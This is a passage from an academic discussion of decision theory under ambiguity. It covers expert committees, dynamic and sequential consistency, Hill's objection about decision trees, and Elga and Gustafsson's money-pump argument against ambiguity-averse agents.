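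With a wider range of opinion, the government may even act against its original experts' unanimous advice. In Bastianello and colleagues' version, the experts' estimates for medium sensitivity range from 0 to 2/3. Once the committee is enlarged, the lowest estimate is 10 for the policy that yields a benefit only if sensitivity is low, and 0 for K, so the government rejects K although every original expert thinks K is twice as good. Bastianello and colleagues accept this because the coming news separates outcomes whose combined chance the experts agreed on, which makes K more uncertain.

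The enlargement also works only for the news it was designed for. Suppose the government will instead learn whether sensitivity is low. Experts 1 and 2 already form a rectangular set for this news, because they agree that the chance of low sensitivity is 1/3. Compare a policy worth 90 unless sensitivity is high with one worth 90 if sensitivity is low and 30 otherwise.

- With the two original experts, the lowest estimates are 45 and 50, so the government chooses the second policy. If it learns that sensitivity isn't low, they are 22.5 and 30, and it still prefers the second.
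- With all four experts, the lowest estimates at the start are 45 and 42, so it chooses the first policy. After learning that sensitivity isn't low, it again has 22.5 and 30, and it switches to the second.

Adding experts has made the government consistent in one tree but inconsistent in another, where it was consistent before. A government that doesn't control what it will learn, or when, may need a different committee for every tree.

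### A new member for Tree 3

We can use the same method on the two-member committee in Tree 3, where both members prefer "a, then d" to "b, then c" but the committee may follow the second plan. We add a third member who has member 2's tastes after heads and member 1's after tails. This member gets 1 from b or c and 0 from a or d, so it expects 1 from "b, then c" and 0 from "a, then d".

The plan "b, then c" is no longer unanimously worse than any alternative. All four plans are now undominated, so in a single choice the committee would accept exactly the plans it might carry out in the tree. It now satisfies Hammond's consequentialism in Tree 3 and is still subtree consistent, though its behaviour hasn't changed. Each original member still expects 0.5 from "b, then c" instead of 2, a loss of 1.5. If the members are people on a board, adding an imaginary colleague who approves of the loss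 does not help them. The same is true of adding Expert 4, since nobody on the original board gives low sensitivity a chance of 5/9.

The method doesn't help in Trees 1 and 2, because the committee itself chooses the branch and there is no coin flip for a new member's preferences to depend on. To make A-minus acceptable alongside A, the committee would have to add someone who simply prefers A-minus to A.

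### Which theories work stage by stage?

Sarin and Wakker ask which alternatives to expected utility an agent can use while working backwards through a given tree. Their condition, sequential consistency, requires the agent to use the same family of theories when it evaluates the tree in stages and when it evaluates whole plans in advance. The agent may still care about the order in which uncertainty is resolved.

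The cautious rule meets this requirement at every stage, provided that the agent forms its set of probabilities for the whole tree by multiplying every combination from the separate stages. Other theories have less room:

- Rank-dependent theories weight an outcome's probability according to how the outcome ranks among the possible ones. They can depart from expected utility only in the last stage.
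- Betweenness theories treat any mixture of two equally good lotteries as equally good. They can depart from it only in the first stage.
- Weighted utility, a special case of betweenness, can't depart from it in any stage.

The bettor's rule from the common-ratio tree is rank-dependent, so she can use her unusual weights only after the first draw. If she wins that draw, she values the 3,000 at 3,000 and the gamble at 2,400. She must then multiply both by 1/4, the plain probability of winning, to get 750 and 600. She plans to take the money, and does. But she still values a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 at 1,040 when it is decided by a single draw, so she gives up reduction.

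How much sequential consistency rules out depends on how we define the family of theories. If the family includes every continuous ranking that favours better outcomes, sequential consistency adds no restriction beyond working backwards. An agent whose ranking of whole plans falls outside the rank-dependent family may only be following a theory that nobody has named yet. Sarin and Wakker suggest using the condition to discover such theories, by finding the smallest sequentially consistent family that contains a given one.

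### Hill's objection to the theorist's tree

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict between the cautious rule and dynamic consistency depends on giving the agent the wrong decision tree. His example is an investor waiting for the results of a drug trial, whose problem has the same structure as the government's. The argument against her assumes that she expects to learn only whether one particular result has occurred.

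Suppose the government thinks it might instead learn nothing before it has to act. It then has three contingencies to plan for: learning that sensitivity is high, learning that it isn't, and learning nothing. It would prefer J if it learned that sensitivity isn't high, and K if it learned nothing. Dynamic consistency, as Hill formulates it, requires the government to prefer J now only if J would be at least as good as K in every contingency it envisages, and better in at least one. Since K would be better if the government learned nothing, it may prefer K now without being inconsistent.

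Hill also proves that if a consistent agent expects exactly the news in the theorist's tree, its set of probabilities must be rectangular for that news. So an agent whose set isn't rectangular is either inconsistent or doesn't expect exactly that news. Hill recommends that analysts check the tree before calling such an agent inconsistent.

This is a good reply when nobody has told the agent what it will learn. If the agent does know, its beliefs about the world have to fit what it expects to learn. In one of Hill's cases, the investor has solid evidence that the chance of a regular trial result is 1/3. After she agrees to be told whether the result is bad, and expects no other news, her probabilities for a regular result range from 2/15 to 4/5. Hill thinks it natural that choosing what to learn should affect current beliefs, since that choice affects what the agent expects to believe later.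 But the evidence for 1/3 hasn't changed, and it is hard to see why a promise of news should undermine it.

Hill uses the same idea to answer the objection that cautious agents refuse free information. Experts 1 and 2 both value K at 60. If the government agrees to learn whether sensitivity is high, it will end up with J, which it now values at 45, so it seems better off refusing. Hill replies that the government should evaluate the offer using the beliefs it would have after accepting. He proves that a consistent agent never has reason to refuse if and only if every probability in its set after accepting is also in its set after refusing. On his account, an agent refuses only when the new information would replace something else it expected to learn.

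### A money pump for ambiguity aversion

Most people would rather bet on a fair coin than on an event with unknown odds. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that agents with such preferences will pay for something they could have kept for free.

Suppose an agent uses the cautious rule with two experts, who put the chance of life on other planets at 0.3 and 0.7. A bet that pays 90 on heads is worth 45 to the agent. A bet that pays 90 if there is life is worth 27, and so is one that pays 90 if there is none. The agent therefore prefers betting on heads to betting on life, and betting on tails to betting against life. Elga and Gustafsson call this pair of preferences ambiguity aversion.

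Now suppose the agent will learn whether the two questions "match", meaning that the coin lands heads and there is life, or it lands tails and there isn't. If they match, the chance of heads equals the chance of life, and if they don't, it equals the chance of no life. The lowest estimate is 0.3 in both cases, so the value of the bet on heads will fall from 45 to 27 whatever the agent learns.

An exploiter can use this as follows.

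1. The agent holds the bet on heads, less a charge of 1, which is worth 44.
2. It can pay another 1 to avoid the news and keep the bet, which is then worth 43.
3. Otherwise it hears the news and can swap its bet for one on life, with no charge.
4. After the news, its own bet would be worth 26 and the bet on life 27, so it would swap. The bet on life is worth only 27 to it now.
5. It foresees this and pays. If it had refused every offer, it would have had the same bet for 1 less.

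Elga and Gustafsson's general proof doesn't use the cautious rule. If the questions match, a bet on heads and a bet on life are the same bet. If they don't match, a bet on life pays exactly when a bet on tails does. If the agent would prefer tails to heads after learning this, it would also prefer the bet on life to the bet on heads, reversing its original preference. If it wouldn't prefer tails, then the bet against life is at least as good as the bet on tails, and its original preference for the bet on tails over the bet against life disappears. In each case, the agent begins with a strict preference that it knows will vanish or reverse whatever it learns, and small charges turn this into a loss.

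The argument assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after the news, and that its ranking of outcomes stays the same. After the news, the agent must ignore what its bets would have paid in cases it has ruled out. There must be charges small enough to make an option slightly worse without reversing a preference. The agent must also know the decision tree and foresee its own choices. It needs to expect itself to choose rationally only at nodes it can reach rationally, so Rabinowicz's worry about trusting an irrational later self doesn't arise. A variant of the argument covers agents without foresight.

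Agents can avoid the problem by dropping one of these assumptions or by changing their probabilities. If the cautious agent enlarges its set until it is rectangular for the news about matching, it values the bet on heads at only 27 from the start and no longer prefers that bet to the one on life. But it then treats a coin it knows to be fair as if the chance of heads could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Hill's agent could change its beliefs when it agrees to hear the news, but it would have to settle on a single probability for life elsewhere to be sure of never having reason to refuse the news.

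Keeping to a plan also works, but the cautious agent would have to keep a bet worth 26 when it could swap for one worth 27. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this kind of resolute choice.

A committee of the same two experts that decides by unanimity isn't ambiguity-averse in Elga and Gustafsson's sense. The expert who puts the chance of life at 0.3 prefers the bet on heads and the other prefers the bet on life, so the committee has a preference gap between the bets. It can refuse to pay and plan to swap only if it learns that the questions match. If they match, the two bets pay the same and the one on life carries no charge, so both experts favour the swap. If they don't, the first expert still prefers the bet on heads, so the committee can keep it. Either way, it ends up at least 1 better off than if it had paid.
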